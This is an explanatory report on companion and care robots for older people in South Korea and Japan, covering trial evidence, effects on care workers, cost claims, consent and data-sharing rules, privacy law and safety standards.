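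A newer Korean trial of older people who live alone, *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), is more encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes what appears to be the same study. In it, 30 people had an AI care robot for two months and 30 did not, and the robot group improved significantly more on isolation, loneliness and depression. Users credited the robot's presence and company, the return of a daily routine, and a greater sense that they could manage. Two months is well within the period when Lee, Nam and colleagues' users were also doing better, so a follow-up at six months or a year would be useful.

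The same review mentions a less favourable Hyodol study, which sorted users into three types by how they used the doll. Loneliness and depression fell in some of these groups, but the declines were not statistically significant.

### A Tokyo trial in which people wrote the robot's lines

A randomised trial in Japan tested a talking robot in private homes. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo. A computer randomly assigned 36 of them to have BOCCO emo, a small tabletop robot, for four weeks. The rest got nothing until the trial ended. The 68 people who finished were 82 years old on average, and 64 were women. None was certified as needing long-term care.

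On the 20-to-80 loneliness scale, the average score fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the comparison group. The robot's estimated effect is the difference, 3.1 points (margin of error 0.4 to 5.9), or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Well-being also improved. Depression fell slightly more in the robot group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Murayama and Takase planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which an earlier trial of Paro had found and which they treated as meaningful. The difference they found was less than half that. They suggest that Japanese people may play down loneliness in questionnaires, or that robots have more effect in care homes than among people who live independently. The earlier result may also have been partly luck. It came from a New Zealand trial with 17 people in each group, according to a table in *Effectiveness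 of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*.

Even so, this is better evidence than any of the before-and-after studies, because season, the passage of time and regression to the mean should affect both groups alike. Participants' expectations could still have affected the results, because they knew whether they had a robot. Staff from SECOM, the security company that provided the service and paid for the research, also brought the questionnaires to participants' homes, so people who had enjoyed a free robot for a month might have given slightly kinder answers.

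The bigger difficulty is that human operators wrote most of the robot's side of the conversation. When a participant spoke to BOCCO emo, the message went to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read out. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. The robot handled greetings, quizzes and reminders automatically, and relatives could send messages through it. Participants exchanged messages with the robot about five or six times a day, and some said afterwards that it felt like talking to a person.

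Murayama and Takase think the findings probably apply to automatic robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. That seems optimistic, since the trial only shows that a little regular attention from strangers, delivered through a cute robot, can make lonely people somewhat less lonely. An automatic robot might do the same, but it would need its own trial. The service with human operators does not save much labour, because they have to be on duty all night.

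In this trial, the companion robot neither crowded out human company, as critics fear, nor encouraged people to socialise, as supporters hope. This result matters for both kinds of robot. People with and without the robot were in touch with friends and relatives about 37 times a month, both before the trial and afterwards. But four weeks is a short time for habits to change, and the estimate is imprecise enough that the robot could have raised or lowered contact by seven or eight times a month.

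### Paro and the plush seal

Researchers have tested Paro, the robotic seal, in much larger trials than the talking dolls, nearly all with people who have dementia. Moyle and colleagues' *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017) reports a trial with 415 people in 28 Australian care homes. Depending on their care home, residents had sessions alone with Paro, sessions alone with a plush toy that looked like Paro, or their usual care.

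This trial is unusually informative because it also tested a plush seal that doesn't move or cry, which helps show how much the robotics add. Moyle and colleagues found that Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but was better than the plush toy only at getting residents to engage with it. The groups did not differ on one standard agitation questionnaire.

So a good part of Paro's benefit may come from having something soft to hold. Engagement is valuable in itself, since many people with advanced dementia spend long hours with nothing to do, but a care home could reasonably try a much cheaper toy first. None of the Hyodol studies described above compared it with an ordinary doll, which would be a useful comparison because so much of Hyodol's appeal lies in its body and its child's face.

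Pooled trials of Paro, a robotic seal, show some reduction in agitation but no clear effect on depression. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined two trials against standard care and found that agitation fell by 0.32 standard deviations. For depression, it combined four trials and found an effect of 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero. This is a useful check on the before-and-after studies of talking robots, which nearly always find that depression improves. However, Paro and Hyodol are different products meant for different people, and a seal that can't talk may do less for a widow living alone than Hyodol, a doll that can.

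Paro also seems to help residents with milder impairment and less agitation more than others. They gained more in a ten-week study described in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, and the researchers recommended reserving Paro for people with low or moderate agitation. This limits its value to staff, because the residents who are hardest to calm are the least likely to respond.

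Another Korean trial, Lim and Oh's *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (2025), tested a robot called PIO in classes for people with dementia. Of the 66 participants at two day-care centres in Daegu, half attended twelve 50-minute classes with the robot over six weeks. Their cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 for those who received usual care. This is a big difference, but the robot group also got ten hours of extra structured activity. A fair test of the robot would give the other group ten hours of classes without one.

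### What happens when the studies are combined?

Satake and colleagues searched for every study of automatic talking devices for older people without dementia, up to November 2024. Of the 17 they found, nine used robots and the rest used voice assistants, chatbots or on-screen characters. On average, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations and depression by 0.46. These figures are close to the 0.29 and 0.41 in Jung and colleagues' study, which came too late for the review.

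The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Satake and colleagues found so few usable comparison groups that they had to base both averages on before-and-after changes. If the studies all slightly exaggerate the benefit in the same way, pooling them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the exaggeration. Half the studies had 18 or fewer people using the device. None used assessors who didn't know who had received it, and the reviewers rated only one study as high quality. They note that the few controlled trials found small differences between groups.

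No study in the review recorded a worsening on average, which is mildly reassuring, but individuals could still have been harmed. In Jung and colleagues' study, 19 people moved into the high-risk group.

The review also compared robots with devices that have no body. Loneliness fell by 0.48 standard deviations with robots and by 0.27 with the other devices. Korean officials would like to know whether this difference is real, because a phone service such as CareCall costs far less per person than a doll. But the robot figure comes from only four studies, and its margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.94, so the true effect of robots could be larger or smaller than that of voice assistants.

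Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, and its data were too incomplete to include in the averages. Nearly all the pooled evidence therefore comes from an older generation of robots. Newer robots may help more because today's models hold much better conversations, but they could also encourage stronger attachment. The older studies provide little evidence about either effect.

The field has little evidence about lasting effects. Satake and colleagues found few studies with long-term follow-up. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Care Robots for Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, reviewed 40 studies of robots for people living at home and reached generally favourable conclusions. However, they give the typical length of a trial as three to eight weeks in one passage and three to eight months in another. Nagata and Satake (2025) gave a talking robot for 16 weeks to people in Osaka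 who had cognitive impairment and lived alone. They concluded that this was practical and that users liked the robot, but called the benefits preliminary and recommended a controlled trial. South Jeolla's doll scheme, by comparison, lasted three years.

### Do care workers gain anything?

The best evidence on care home staff comes from the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, who studied Japanese nursing homes with and without robots in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Well-run homes are more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff, which would bias a simple comparison, so the economists used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots. If more generous subsidies affect staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, any difference in staffing between more and less generous prefectures is due to the robots.

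The economists found that robots led homes to employ more people, mainly care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. They also found that regular nurses earned less per month, which they interpret as a sign of a lighter workload. The results would be wrong if generous prefectures also helped care homes in other ways, which is quite possible. But the findings fit the economists' later work, in which homes that adopted robots kept more staff, used physical restraints less and had fewer pressure sores. The link with staffing was strongest for monitoring devices.

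This is good for care workers but conflicts with the Japanese government's hope that technology will let each worker look after more residents. A home that buys robots and then hires more people has become a better place to work, and perhaps to live, but it has not reduced the demand for labour. Robots may still ease the shortage of care workers if they help keep people in the job who would otherwise have left.

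In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes how robots made extra work for care staff. He did fieldwork in a care home near Tokyo that was trying out three machines. Staff gave up on Hug, a lifting robot, after a few days because it took too long to wheel from room to room and suited only a few residents. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions so that residents would join in. Paro was more popular, though staff had to watch it because one resident kept trying to pull off its fur. Somebody also had to charge, clean, explain and put away each machine.

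The two accounts can be reconciled because they mostly cover different kinds of robot. Most robots in the economists' nursing homes were monitoring devices, which run in the background once installed. Wright watched robots that were used directly with residents, and those needed a staff member nearby. The Japanese ministry's own trials, in which bed sensors saved each night worker 17 minutes, are consistent with this explanation. Wright's book describes one home and machines that are now several years old, so better robots may need less attention. But companion robots in care homes are also used directly with residents, like the robots that created work for staff in his study.

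Paro may lighten the work in a different way, by making residents easier to care for. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* assigned six group homes to use the seal either once or three times a week for a month, with little help from staff. Among the 85 residents, three sessions a week significantly reduced how burdensome caregivers found residents' symptoms. The symptoms themselves also eased, but the change fell just short of significance. With only six homes, one unusually good or bad manager could have influenced the outcome, and no home went without Paro for comparison. Still, the trial is one of the few to measure how a companion robot affects caregivers.

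Supporters of care robots often promise that the robots will both save work and improve residents' lives. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* examined the studies behind this promise, and Paro was the most studied device. Seven studies found significant benefits for residents' well-being, and another 13 looked at whether Paro reduces problems such as agitation. Two found that residents needed less medication for psychiatric symptoms. These are mostly benefits to residents. Calmer residents presumably take less staff time, but a care home can't count on that saving until someone measures it.

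#### The people behind the Korean dolls

In South Korea, the workers most affected by companion robots are those who install them in people's homes and respond to the robots' alerts. Shin and Jeon spent more than 18 months observing training sessions, installations, repairs and managers' meetings, and interviewed users, caregivers and company staff. They concluded in their symposium paper that the quality of robotic care depends on the people who manage the robot and check its monitoring app. Local projects usually had a two-year budget, so this support was at risk once the initial money ran out.

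Automatic screening could help these workers find people who need attention, but it could also produce many false alarms. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* tested whether software could spot depression from the way people use Hyodol, without a questionnaire. The software caught most of the people at risk but also flagged many who weren't, which the researchers warn could create unnecessary follow-up work and extra costs. For example, if a city had 1,000 users and 180 were at high risk, the same share as at the end of Jung and colleagues' study, wrongly flagging even 40% of the other 820 would give social workers 328 unnecessary checks.

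Some of those visits might still help, since the people visited are old and mostly alone. But the benefit would then come from the visit itself, which the city has to pay for.

Researchers have studied families much less than users or staff. Hyodol's research list includes a 2022 randomised trial on relatives who care for someone with cognitive impairment. The same researchers also ran the six-week trial, so the two may overlap. Hyodol's app might reduce or increase relatives' worry, but Jung and colleagues did not measure either effect.

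### Could the benefits be worth 800 billion won?

The Korean health ministry has estimated the benefits of care technology at 800 billion won over five years, about twice what the government intends to invest under its October 2026 road map. Whether the estimate is plausible depends heavily on which devices produce the benefits and how.

Companion dolls could not save 160 billion won a year at anything like their present scale. With roughly 14,500 Hyodols in use, each would have to save about 11 million won a year, about seven times its price. One way to save that much would be to keep people out of care homes. A year of care for a resident with the most severe needs costs about 34 million won, so the dolls would have to keep about 4,700 such people at home each year, nearly a third of all users, even before counting the cost of their care at home. None of the Hyodol studies above measured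 whether users entered a care home later, spent less time in hospital or needed fewer visits.

Sensors and smart diapers are better candidates, but 160 billion won a year is a large sum for them too. If a sensor system saved each night worker 17 minutes a night, as in the Japanese trials, a post staffed every night would gain about 103 hours a year. At an assumed labour cost of 15,000 won an hour, that is worth roughly 1.55 million won. Reaching 160 billion won would take more than 100,000 such posts, or about one for every eight care workers South Korea will have when its workforce peaks in 2034, and most Korean care workers visit people at home during the day.

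Other benefits, such as fewer falls, fewer pressure sores or relatives being able to stay in their jobs, could make up the difference. They may be worth more than the minutes saved, but they need separate evidence. Freeing 17 minutes of a night worker's time saves the home money only if it then pays for fewer hours. If the worker uses the time to sit with a resident who can't sleep, the resident may be better off, but the home's costs stay the same.

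## Who consents to the robot, and who sees what it records?

A companion robot in a Korean home can send information about its user to the manufacturer, relatives and a local welfare centre. Korean law generally requires separate consent for health data, but the state can collect such data without consent when another law requires it to check on someone. In Japanese care homes, a relative can agree to a bed sensor on a resident's behalf. In both countries, it is unclear who can consent for a person with dementia who has no court-appointed guardian.

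### What the robot sends, and to whom

Besides conversation, Hyodol records touch, movement and the answers to its daily questions about health and mood. Jung and colleagues also had logs of how often people started a chat, stroked or knocked the doll, and used its songs, exercises, quizzes or religious material. Each of these records is fairly harmless alone, but a relative who saw them all could learn when an old woman gets up, whether she is taking her pills, how low she feels and perhaps how devout she is.

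Kim reported that in 2021 the doll already sent each day's information immediately to the user's children and the responsible social worker. For the newer version, Jung and colleagues describe an app that shares "all monitoring data" with guardians and welfare centres. Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, gave AFP a narrower account, in which users consent before the company shares certain health information with welfare workers. Both could be true if users agree to the whole arrangement at the start. But "monitoring data" is vague, and a user would probably want to know whether her daughter sees only that she has taken her medicine, or also that she told the doll she was unhappy.

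Other people can also read some of the conversations. Researchers studying the ChatGPT-based Hyodol could analyse what users had told it, much of it about their feelings. Those users were in a study, so the company may treat other people's conversations differently. In Daejeon, a woman told her doll that she wanted to end her life, and control-centre staff learned of it. Few people would object to that alert, but to catch such a sentence, software has to check what every user says, including the great majority who are in no danger.

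Visitors talk near the doll too. A neighbour who drops in for coffee and complains about her son-in-law probably hasn't agreed to anything.

Users control some messages directly. According to Smart City Korea, holding the hand of one of the dolls in Uijeongbu for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to the phone of a guardian or official. Most other data go out without the user doing anything.

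### Does OpenAI receive the conversations?

What users say to Hyodol probably reaches servers outside the company's control, at least as text, because Hyodol uses ChatGPT, which runs on such servers and can't answer users without receiving their words. Kim Ji-hee says the company uses voice recordings only internally, to train its chatbot. But software can turn speech into text before ChatGPT receives it, so the company could keep every recording in South Korea and still send the words abroad.

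Hyodol may remove names before sending conversations to the model, or reach the model through a data centre in South Korea. Removing names gives limited protection, because a woman who talks about her village, her late husband and her hip operation is easy to identify. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would not train its models on business customers' data unless they opted in, but a user may still object to a foreign company having her words.

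A robot maker could easily tell families most of what they need to know by following a guide to writing privacy policies from South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The guide, *개인정보 처리방침 작성지침* (2024), has chapters on retention periods, recipients, contractors, transfers abroad and sensitive data.

### What Korean privacy law requires

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act treats information about health and beliefs as sensitive. A company needs separate consent to use it, unless another law requires or allows the use. When asking, the company must explain what it will collect, why and for how long. It must also tell people that they can refuse, and whether refusing has any disadvantage. It can't withhold a service because someone declines to give more than the minimum the service needs. A woman who wants medicine reminders should therefore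 be able to keep a companion doll without letting the company train a chatbot on her voice.

The law is less strict about contractors. A company that hires another firm to process data must disclose this and supervise the firm, but it doesn't usually need consent. Sending data abroad normally requires separate consent, unless a contract with the user makes the processing or storage necessary. In that case the company can disclose the transfer in its privacy policy or notify users. Hyodol might therefore be able to use OpenAI lawfully without asking each user, and an 81-year-old who never goes online would be unlikely to find out.

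In its best-known chatbot case, the commission fined the start-up Scatter Lab a total of 103.3 million won in April 2021 over Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old woman. Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on private messages that people had given to its relationship-advice apps. Its privacy policy mentioned "new service development", but the commission decided that users could not have expected this phrase to cover a chatbot built from their messages. Although Iruda was not a care device, a robot maker that trains on lonely people's conversations would be unwise to rely on similar wording.

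In *A study on community care using AI technology*, Kang (2023) argues that the act protects personal data but leaves protection against intrusion into private life unclear. Even if a company handled every record lawfully, a user in a small home could still feel that her children were watching her. Kang recommends telling users in detail who will see their information, how much they will see and how long they will have it.

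### What people sign for the state's home sensors

The Korean health ministry publishes the full application form for a similar service, which puts emergency sensors in the homes of disabled people and of older people, mostly those living alone. The main unit has an emergency button and a radar sensor facing where the person sleeps. With the other sensors and a wearable device, the system can record breathing, heart rate, activity and steps. In an emergency it can provide still pictures and answer a video call automatically, and the newest version can make AI check-up calls. Local doll schemes may use different forms, but this one is a reasonable guide to what the state considers adequate.

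The ministry tells applicants in its guide to the service, *2026년 독거노인·장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내*, that it collects their personal and health data without consent. It relies on exceptions in the privacy act and on welfare laws, including one that requires the state to check on the safety of older people living alone. Applicants still sign at the bottom of the page to confirm they have heard the explanation and agree. Officials can refuse or end the service if someone doesn't agree to the contents of the application.

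The ministry has a reasonable case. An emergency service can't work without an address, and it is more honest to tell people that than to pretend they have a choice. The same argument might apply to a doll's fall alerts, if a local government provides the doll as part of its duty to check on people. Chatbot training would be much harder to justify this way.

The ministry also lists who receives the data:

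| Recipient | Main information |
|---|---|
| Fire service | Name, address, phone numbers, emergency contacts, video calls, illnesses and problems with sight, hearing or movement |
| Health ministry, local governments, monitoring centre and local providers | All of the above, plus resident registration number, emergency photographs, room readings, breathing, heart rate, activity and any artificial-heart surgery |
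| Equipment companies | Much the same as the ministry, but without the registration number, photographs or video |

All of them may keep the data for five years after the person leaves the service. The equipment companies receive it to install and maintain the equipment and to improve the service. An installer may well need to know about heart surgery, but it is hard to see why a repair company would need someone's breathing records years after the equipment is gone.

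### Who can sign for someone else?

Relatives, neighbours, care workers and social workers can apply for the emergency service on a person's behalf. The form has a space for the applicant's relationship to the person. Before selecting anyone, local staff must confirm that the person agrees to the installation and wants to take part. If the person has dementia, the ministry's installation checklist also requires a guardian to be present.

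That is sensible for the installation, but "guardian" may just mean the relative who looks after the person. In South Korea, an adult child becomes a parent's legal representative only if a family court appoints them, and most families never ask it to. The privacy act lets legal representatives consent for children under 14 but has no comparable rule for adults with dementia. When Cheongju lends a doll to someone with dementia, a daughter's signature shows that the family wants it but may not count as the user's consent.

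The people who help a user decide may also have a stake in the decision. A daughter who signs the consent form may also get the app, and a welfare worker who explains the doll may receive its reports. Both probably want the doll for good reasons, but neither is well placed to argue against it.

### Does refusing or leaving cost anything?

Users can leave the emergency service at any time, and the local centre must act on the request immediately. They can also receive home care and other welfare services, and the rules bar a centre from removing the sensors against their wishes just because one of those services has ended.

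Leaving can still make it harder to get the equipment back. Someone who quits within 30 days of installation and then changes their mind must apply again as a new user. If equipment is short, they go on a waiting list, which centres rank by points for things like age, disability and income. Once the list exceeds 20% of a centre's equipment, the centre stops taking applications.

Accepting a doll might make a user ineligible for the ministry's emergency sensors. The ministry excludes people who already have a similar service that automatically reports emergencies to 119. Hyodol can connect a user to 119 when she calls for help, so a strict official might decide that it counts. She would then have no smoke detector linked to the fire service, and if she later gave up the doll, she might have to wait for the sensors. The ministry could prevent this by stating that a companion robot doesn't count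 as a similar service.

Some of the pressure to accept a robot is informal. South Jeolla chose doll users from the clients of its visiting service, and a woman who depends on her support worker may be reluctant to refuse something the worker recommends. It would be easy to tell her clearly that the visits will continue whether or not she accepts the doll.

Withdrawing consent also gets harder as users grow fond of the robot. Jin Deok-soon, the bereaved woman who had a Hyodol on a three-month trial, could not bear to give it back. If the only way to stop the recording is to return the doll, many users will put up with the recording. A manufacturer could instead let them turn off data sharing and keep the doll, with its songs and scripted lines.

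### When the loan ends, the user dies or the company closes

Users of the state's sensors must return them within 14 days of leaving. If they don't, staff can enter the home and remove the equipment, and the application form asks people whether they agree to this. When the registered user in a couple dies, the centre asks the surviving spouse whether to keep the sensors, and the spouse has to sign a new application. This is a good rule because one spouse's agreement shouldn't commit the other to another few years of monitoring.

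Unlike a smoke detector, a doll may hold the user's medicine times and messages that her daughter recorded, and someone has to erase these before another person gets it. Her family may want to keep the doll or any recordings of her voice, but she might have hated the idea of her children listening to them.

Korean law requires companies to delete personal information once they no longer need it, unless another law makes them keep it. Hyodol has held a patent since 2020 on a method of storing only the "valid" data from a user's patterns. If the doll uses this method, the company may have less to delete than one would expect from the number of sensors. But deleting a recording does not remove what a chatbot has already learned from it.

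The privacy acts of South Korea and Japan cover only information about living people. After a user dies, her recordings lose most of their legal protection unless they also identify someone living, such as a son she talked about. Each scheme therefore needs its own rules on who gets the doll and the recordings, and when the company deletes its copies. Ideally, users would be asked about this while they can still answer.

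Users can also lose a robot when its manufacturer closes. In December 2024 the American company Embodied told families that it was shutting down and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, was likely to stop working because it relied on online services. If Hyodol's maker closed, the doll might still play some scripted lines, but the AI conversation and the alerts would probably stop. If the company sold its business, Korean law would require it to tell users beforehand that their data would be transferred and how they could object.

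### What Japan requires for sensors and cameras

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information also gives sensitive data extra protection, but it defines health data more narrowly than South Korean law does. Its definition covers medical history, disability, test results and treatment, and a business normally needs consent to collect them. The regulator does not treat a pulse or blood-pressure reading as sensitive if a business obtains it outside medical care and health checks. A companion robot that measured its owner's pulse at home might therefore be collecting ordinary personal data in Japan but sensitive data in South Korea. If the owner told the robot that she had had cancer, both countries would treat that information as sensitive.

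A business generally needs consent to send data abroad from Japan, and must first explain the destination country's privacy rules. It doesn't need consent if Japan recognises that country's protection as equivalent or if the recipient guarantees equivalent protection itself. In June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data for training without consent.

Sometimes the outsider is a person, like the operators who wrote BOCCO emo's replies in the Tokyo trial. Users of such a service need to know that if they tell the robot about a bad night, a stranger, and not just a computer, will hear about it.

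The most specific rule on bedside devices in care homes is a condition of the productivity fee. Before a home puts a monitoring device in someone's room, the MHLW requires it to explain the device to the resident or family and get their consent. The higher tier of the fee requires monitoring devices in every resident's room, but the home may switch a device off if the resident or family wishes, so it need not lose the money because one person objects.

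The rule's weak point is that the home can ask the resident "or" the family, so a son could agree to a sensor for a mother who is able to decide for herself. The rule also covers devices that reveal very different things, from a pad under the mattress that registers movement to a camera that may show a resident undressing. A good explanation would include a look at the staff's screen and a clear answer on whether anyone stores the pictures.

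General guidance from the regulator and the MHLW lets care providers assume that residents agree to ordinary uses of their data in care, if the provider has posted a notice and nobody objects. Staff may also tell relatives about the condition of someone with severe dementia without her consent, as far as her care requires. This second rule makes sense for a phone call about a fall, but it is a poor fit for an app that lets a relative follow her movements all day.

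When someone can't judge the consequences of consenting, the regulator expects a legal representative to decide. Many residents with dementia have no appointed representative, so homes tend to ask the family, as in South Korea. Under the ministry's guidelines on helping people with dementia make decisions, first issued in 2018, staff should start by assuming that the person can decide. They should explain things in a way the person can follow, check the answer more than once, and pay attention to gestures and expressions. The guidelines don't set rules for deciding on someone's behalf. By their standard, though, a resident who keeps pulling the sensor off her bed is expressing a view, even if her son has signed the consent form.

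### Would these safeguards have worked for the people in the Hyodol study?

Half of the 278 people in Jung and colleagues' study had no formal schooling, and another 38% had only finished elementary school. Some will have learned to read well anyway, but many would have struggled with a form like the ministry's, which runs to four pages and cites legal articles by number. An online privacy policy would have been almost useless to them. A spoken explanation could work much better. Caregivers from local welfare centres had already taught participants to use the doll, so they could have explained the data too. But 93% of participants lived alone and had nobody at home to discuss it with afterwards.

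The researchers got written consent to use the survey data as part of the consent to remote mental healthcare, so someone who wanted the counselling may not have realised that the research was separate. The researchers also analysed usage logs, which record different information from a questionnaire. They state that everyone gave informed consent, so the form may well have covered the logs.

The hospital's ethics board approved the study on 19 April 2024, more than five weeks after the first round of surveys ended. Welfare or hospital staff may have carried out those surveys as part of the service, and the researchers may have got approval later to analyse the results, which would not be unusual. Even so, some people had been living with the doll for four months before the board approved the research.

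### How could consent be better?

The explanation should be given aloud, with the doll in the room and the relative's app open. A user who sees her own mood score on a phone will understand data sharing much faster than one who hears about "monitoring data". She should then get separate choices about emergency alerts, daily answers, conversations and chatbot training. Chatbot training should be off unless she asks for it.

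Staff should also ask again later. People can't really know what it is like to live with a talking doll until they have tried it, and their memory or their relationship with their children may change. The state's emergency service already requires a visit every six months, or every three months for people at high risk, and doll schemes could use similar visits. If staff spent 20 minutes on the subject twice a year with each of South Jeolla's 1,100 users, it would take:

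- 1,100 users × 2 conversations × 20 minutes = about 733 hours a year

That is a little over a third of one full-time job, spread over 22 cities and counties.

A trial period would also help, but the user would become attached to the doll while learning what it does. Schemes could reduce this problem by sharing only emergency alerts during the trial, then asking for consent to share anything else separately from asking whether she wants to keep the doll.

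The main objection to strict consent is that it would exclude the people who most need help. Nam's account of Korea's social robots begins with isolated older people who refused surveys and avoided services. Someone who is severely depressed may turn down anything that involves a long conversation with an official, and someone with dementia may fail any test of understanding. The dolls would then go mainly to people with good memories and attentive children. This is a serious drawback, and the case of the woman in Daejeon who reached a hospital shows what excluded people could lose.

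But the objection is much stronger for safety alerts than for the rest of the data. A scheme could give a doll with emergency alerts even to someone who couldn't understand how a language model works, after a short explanation and a simple yes, and take it away if she seemed to dislike it. It could still require fuller consent before sending her conversations to relatives or using them for training.

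That still doesn't solve the problem for a person with advanced dementia who loves the doll and doesn't know that it records her. A robot that sends no data may be better for her, and a robotic seal can be pleasant to hold without sending any. Japan's subsidy criteria instead encourage data sharing, by giving communication devices extra points for sending data to staff.

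## What safety rules must the robots meet, and do any cover emotional design?

A companion robot sold in Japan or South Korea must meet rules on electrical parts and radio equipment. The main international standard for care robots is voluntary and mostly covers robots that could injure someone by moving. South Korea's AI law requires companies to tell users when a product runs on generative AI. Neither country has a binding rule on whether a robot doll may speak as if it were the user's grandchild, or on how attached users may become to it.

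### The standard for care robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, its safety standard for personal care robots, in 2014. The standard covers robots that move around to do tasks or exchange information, robots that support or strengthen the body, and robots that carry people.

Under the standard, a manufacturer first lists the ways its robot could hurt someone, such as a battery fire, a trapped finger, a collision or a wrong decision by the software. It estimates how likely and how serious each injury would be. It then reduces each risk, preferably by changing the design. If that isn't enough, it adds guards or protective controls, and it uses warnings only for any remaining risk. Finally, it checks that the measures work.

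If a machine loses power while lifting a woman out of bed, she could fall, so the designer might choose a mechanism that locks when the power fails. A sensor could stop the lift if her arm gets caught, and the manual would give staff a maximum weight. In 2014, Panasonic obtained one of the first certificates under the standard for Resyone, a care bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair.

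ISO 13482 is a poor fit for a talking doll like Hyodol, which doesn't move around and doesn't lift or carry anyone. The standard also excludes robot toys. Lovot, which follows people around on wheels, fits better, but even for Lovot, compliance would focus on preventing falls and burns. The standard has no test for whether users stop seeing their friends or feel guilty about leaving the robot at home.

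Two standards address emotional design. Korean and Japanese companies can use them, but neither country requires it. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, lists deception, needless human likeness and addiction to a robot among its hazards. IEEE 7014, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2024, covers machines that imitate empathy.

A newer standard, ISO 31101, covers the organisation that runs a robot service. According to *Robot Industry*, METI's page of announcements, Japan proposed the standard, which dates from November 2023. Under it, the operator assesses the risks at its own site, trains its staff, plans what to do when something goes wrong, and learns from accidents. For a transfer robot, the operator would usually be the care home. For dolls lent to people at home, it would be the city or whichever body runs the scheme on the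 city's behalf.

ISO 31101 is probably more useful for Korea's doll schemes than ISO 13482. A soft doll is unlikely to injure anyone directly, but a user could be harmed if she calls for help and nobody answers. An operator that followed ISO 31101 would have to assign someone to check that people were using their devices, which some local governments don't do. But both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

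### What is compulsory?

Both countries require safety checks on electrical products, and how strict they are depends on the product. In South Korea, the riskiest products need laboratory tests and a factory inspection before they can carry the KC safety mark, while makers of the least risky can declare that they comply. Japan's PSE mark works in a similar way. An outside body must check a mains adapter, for instance, while the manufacturer or importer can arrange its own tests of a lithium-ion battery. Both countries require separate approval for radio equipment, such as the equipment that connects a doll to the mobile phone network.

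These checks cover only the battery, charger and transmitter inside Hyodol's soft body. Hyodol looks like a child, but that doesn't make it a children's product. South Korea has stricter safety rules for products meant for children aged 13 or under, including limits on harmful chemicals, but Hyodol's users are mostly in their 80s. This gap is slightly awkward because some people with advanced dementia put things in their mouths.

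South Korea's robot promotion act, as translated by KLRI, a state legal research institute, includes a chapter on the "operational safety certification" of robots that travel outdoors. A delivery robot needs this certificate to use the pavement, but a companion robot that stays at home does not, even though it has closer contact with the older person it lives with.

Security rules are looser. Both countries offer voluntary security certification for connected devices, and Japanese care providers must declare basic security precautions to get the purchase subsidy. Emotional design makes security more important because a criminal who could speak through a doll would be speaking in a voice the user trusts.

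Here is how the main rules apply to a companion robot:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Electrical, battery and radio safety | Compulsory in both countries |
| Medical-device approval | Compulsory if the product counts as a medical device |
| Outdoor robot certificate (Korea) | Needed to use pavements |
| Welfare equipment listing | Condition of payment by long-term care insurance |
| Care-technology catalogue (Japan) | Usual condition of the purchase subsidy |
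| ISO 13482 and ISO 31101 | Voluntary |

If a defective product injures someone, both countries' product liability laws can make the manufacturer pay even if the victim can't prove carelessness. These laws work fairly well when a battery burns a user's hand. It is harder to say who should pay when a doll's alert never arrives, because the cause might be a bad sensor, a gap in mobile coverage or a control room with nobody on duty. 헤럴드경제 reports that the National Assembly researchers want the central government to set rules on responsibility for malfunctions and to guarantee another service to people who refuse AI care.

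### When is a care robot a medical device?

Both countries classify a product largely by its intended purpose. Machines that help with daily life usually aren't medical devices, but a machine meant to diagnose or treat disease is, and its maker must meet requirements that get stricter as the risk increases.

One machine can therefore count as a medical device while a similar one does not. In 2015 Japan's health ministry approved one version of HAL, a powered suit made by the Japanese company Cyberdyne, as a medical device for people with certain nerve and muscle diseases. Cyberdyne sells other versions for lifting and exercise without that approval. Classification can also differ between countries. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the robotic seal Paro as a medical device in 2009, but in Japan people can buy it as an ordinary product.

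Medical rules also change as devices become more automated. In the draft *의료기기 품목 및 품목별 등급에 관한 규정* (식품의약품안전처, 2024), South Korea's food and drug safety ministry proposed grading self-driving powered wheelchairs by how well they can locate themselves, map their surroundings and plan a route, and by where people use them. It also proposed adding 42 new categories of medical device. A medical device can also be welfare equipment. For example, South Korea's long-term care insurance pays for ordinary wheelchairs, which are medical devices there.

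A robot that talks, monitors and gives reminders is harder to classify. Yun (2026), in *Care Robots*, describes an unnamed Korean start-up that applied in May 2026 to test an AI care robot under a "regulatory sandbox", which temporarily exempts a product from rules that would otherwise block it. Four months later, the start-up was still in preliminary talks. Officials had not decided whether the robot was a medical device or a welfare device, and several agencies were still discussing AI safety, personal data and the existing standards.

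By law, a company should hear the result within 30 days of its formal application, but the preliminary talks before that don't count toward the limit. The sandbox system covers eight sectors under six ministries. Applications to the technology sandbox fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, even as demand for AI exemptions grew. In August 2026 the prime minister promised a single support centre for applicants. Lee Won-woo, a law professor at Seoul National University, told Yun that a single point of entry was not enough, and that someone needed the authority to settle disagreements between ministries.

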